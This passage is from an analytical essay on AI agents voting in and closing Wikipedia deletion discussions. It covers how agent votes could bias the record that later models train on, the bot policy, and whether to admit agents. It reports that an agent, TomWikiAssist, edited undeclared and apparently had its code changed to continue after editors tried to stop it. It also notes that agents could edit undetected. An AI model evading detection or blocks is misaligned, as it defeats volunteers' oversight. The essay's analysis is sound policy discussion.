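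Votes also become training data for later models. Suppose that people cast a share *h* of their votes for Delete on some type of subject, and agents cast a fraction *a* of all votes. Each new generation of agents learns the overall share of Delete votes from the record, *r*, but votes Delete slightly more often, by an amount *b*. If the human voters don't change, the record eventually settles at:

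r = h + ab / (1 − a)

If *h* is 55% and *b* is five percentage points, the overall share of Delete votes would rise to 56.3% when agents cast a fifth of the votes, 60% when they cast half, and 75% when they cast four fifths. A small bias therefore stays small while people cast most of the votes, but grows quickly once agents do. It would add to any bias already in the human decisions.

Even an agent without such a bias could make the record misleading. If human editors are split 55 to 45 in favour of deletion, an agent that always votes for the likelier outcome will vote Delete every time. If it cast a fifth of the votes, the recorded share for deletion would rise to 64%, and a model later trained on that record would underestimate how divided editors are. The agent's votes would reflect its prediction of what others think and add no new judgment about the subject.

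Developers could leave agents' votes out of the training data if the accounts were clearly labelled. They would still have to allow for people who changed their votes because of what an agent wrote, and they couldn't remove votes from agents that nobody had identified.

### Closing discussions

Software could close most discussions correctly just by counting votes, but this would save little time because a human closer needs only a few minutes for the easy cases. Even with the 93.5% accuracy of Mayfield and Black's best program, an agent would reach a different result from a human closer in about 1,400 discussions a year. Some of those results would be defensible, because two human closers might also disagree, but many would lead to appeals, which take up more of volunteers' time.

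An agent would get feedback mainly from these appeals. If no one responded to a closure, the agent couldn't tell whether editors agreed with it or just didn't think it was worth arguing about.

An agent that closed deletion discussions would affect the record more than an agent in any other role, because researchers treat the closer's decision as the correct answer. A model trained on the agent's closures would learn to copy the agent, and its accuracy on later closures by the same agent would be no evidence that it had learned what editors accept.

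Under Wikipedia's rules, deleting pages is the least likely role for an AI agent. Deletion requires administrator powers, and only an administrator may operate a bot that has them. The community must also agree to the task before the approval process begins.

### Whether editors should admit agents

The main argument for admitting agents is that they can't get corrections of their own reasoning any other way. The bot policy already provides a cautious way to admit them, with a limited trial and permission that the community can withdraw. Editors can also monitor a declared agent, and developers can filter out its contributions, whereas a complete ban gives operators a reason to hide. One editor in the debate about TomWikiAssist bet that anyone in the thread could build an agent that edited undetected. This may be too pessimistic, since volunteers had spotted TomWikiAssist's writing before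 it declared itself, but that agent was unsophisticated.

Opponents can point out that volunteers do most of the work of correcting an agent, while its developer gets most of the benefit from its training. An agent can produce in seconds an argument that takes a person an hour to check. Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them.

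Blocking is also a weaker sanction against an agent than against a person, who may care about their reputation. An agent's operator can change the software or open another account. The Wikipedian reports evidence that TomWikiAssist's code changed between the editors' two attempts to stop it.

Looking for references is one of the few tasks for beginners that give practice in judging sources. If agents did most of it, fewer people might learn to judge sources well enough to supervise agents, and later agents would have fewer experienced editors to learn from.

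These objections apply much more strongly to voting and closing than to searching for sources. If an agent searches only when an editor asks, the editor has chosen to spend time checking the results and remains responsible for what they post. Editors could test this by offering searches for a random half of requests and comparing the time people spent and the sources they found. Newcomers could search first and then compare their results with the agent's.

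Developers can get feedback for their agents outside Wikipedia, so the need for it is not a strong reason to let agents vote. They could pay experienced editors to argue with an agent about copies of old cases. The agent would still get replies to its own reasons, but its mistakes wouldn't affect any articles, and volunteers wouldn't have to correct them.
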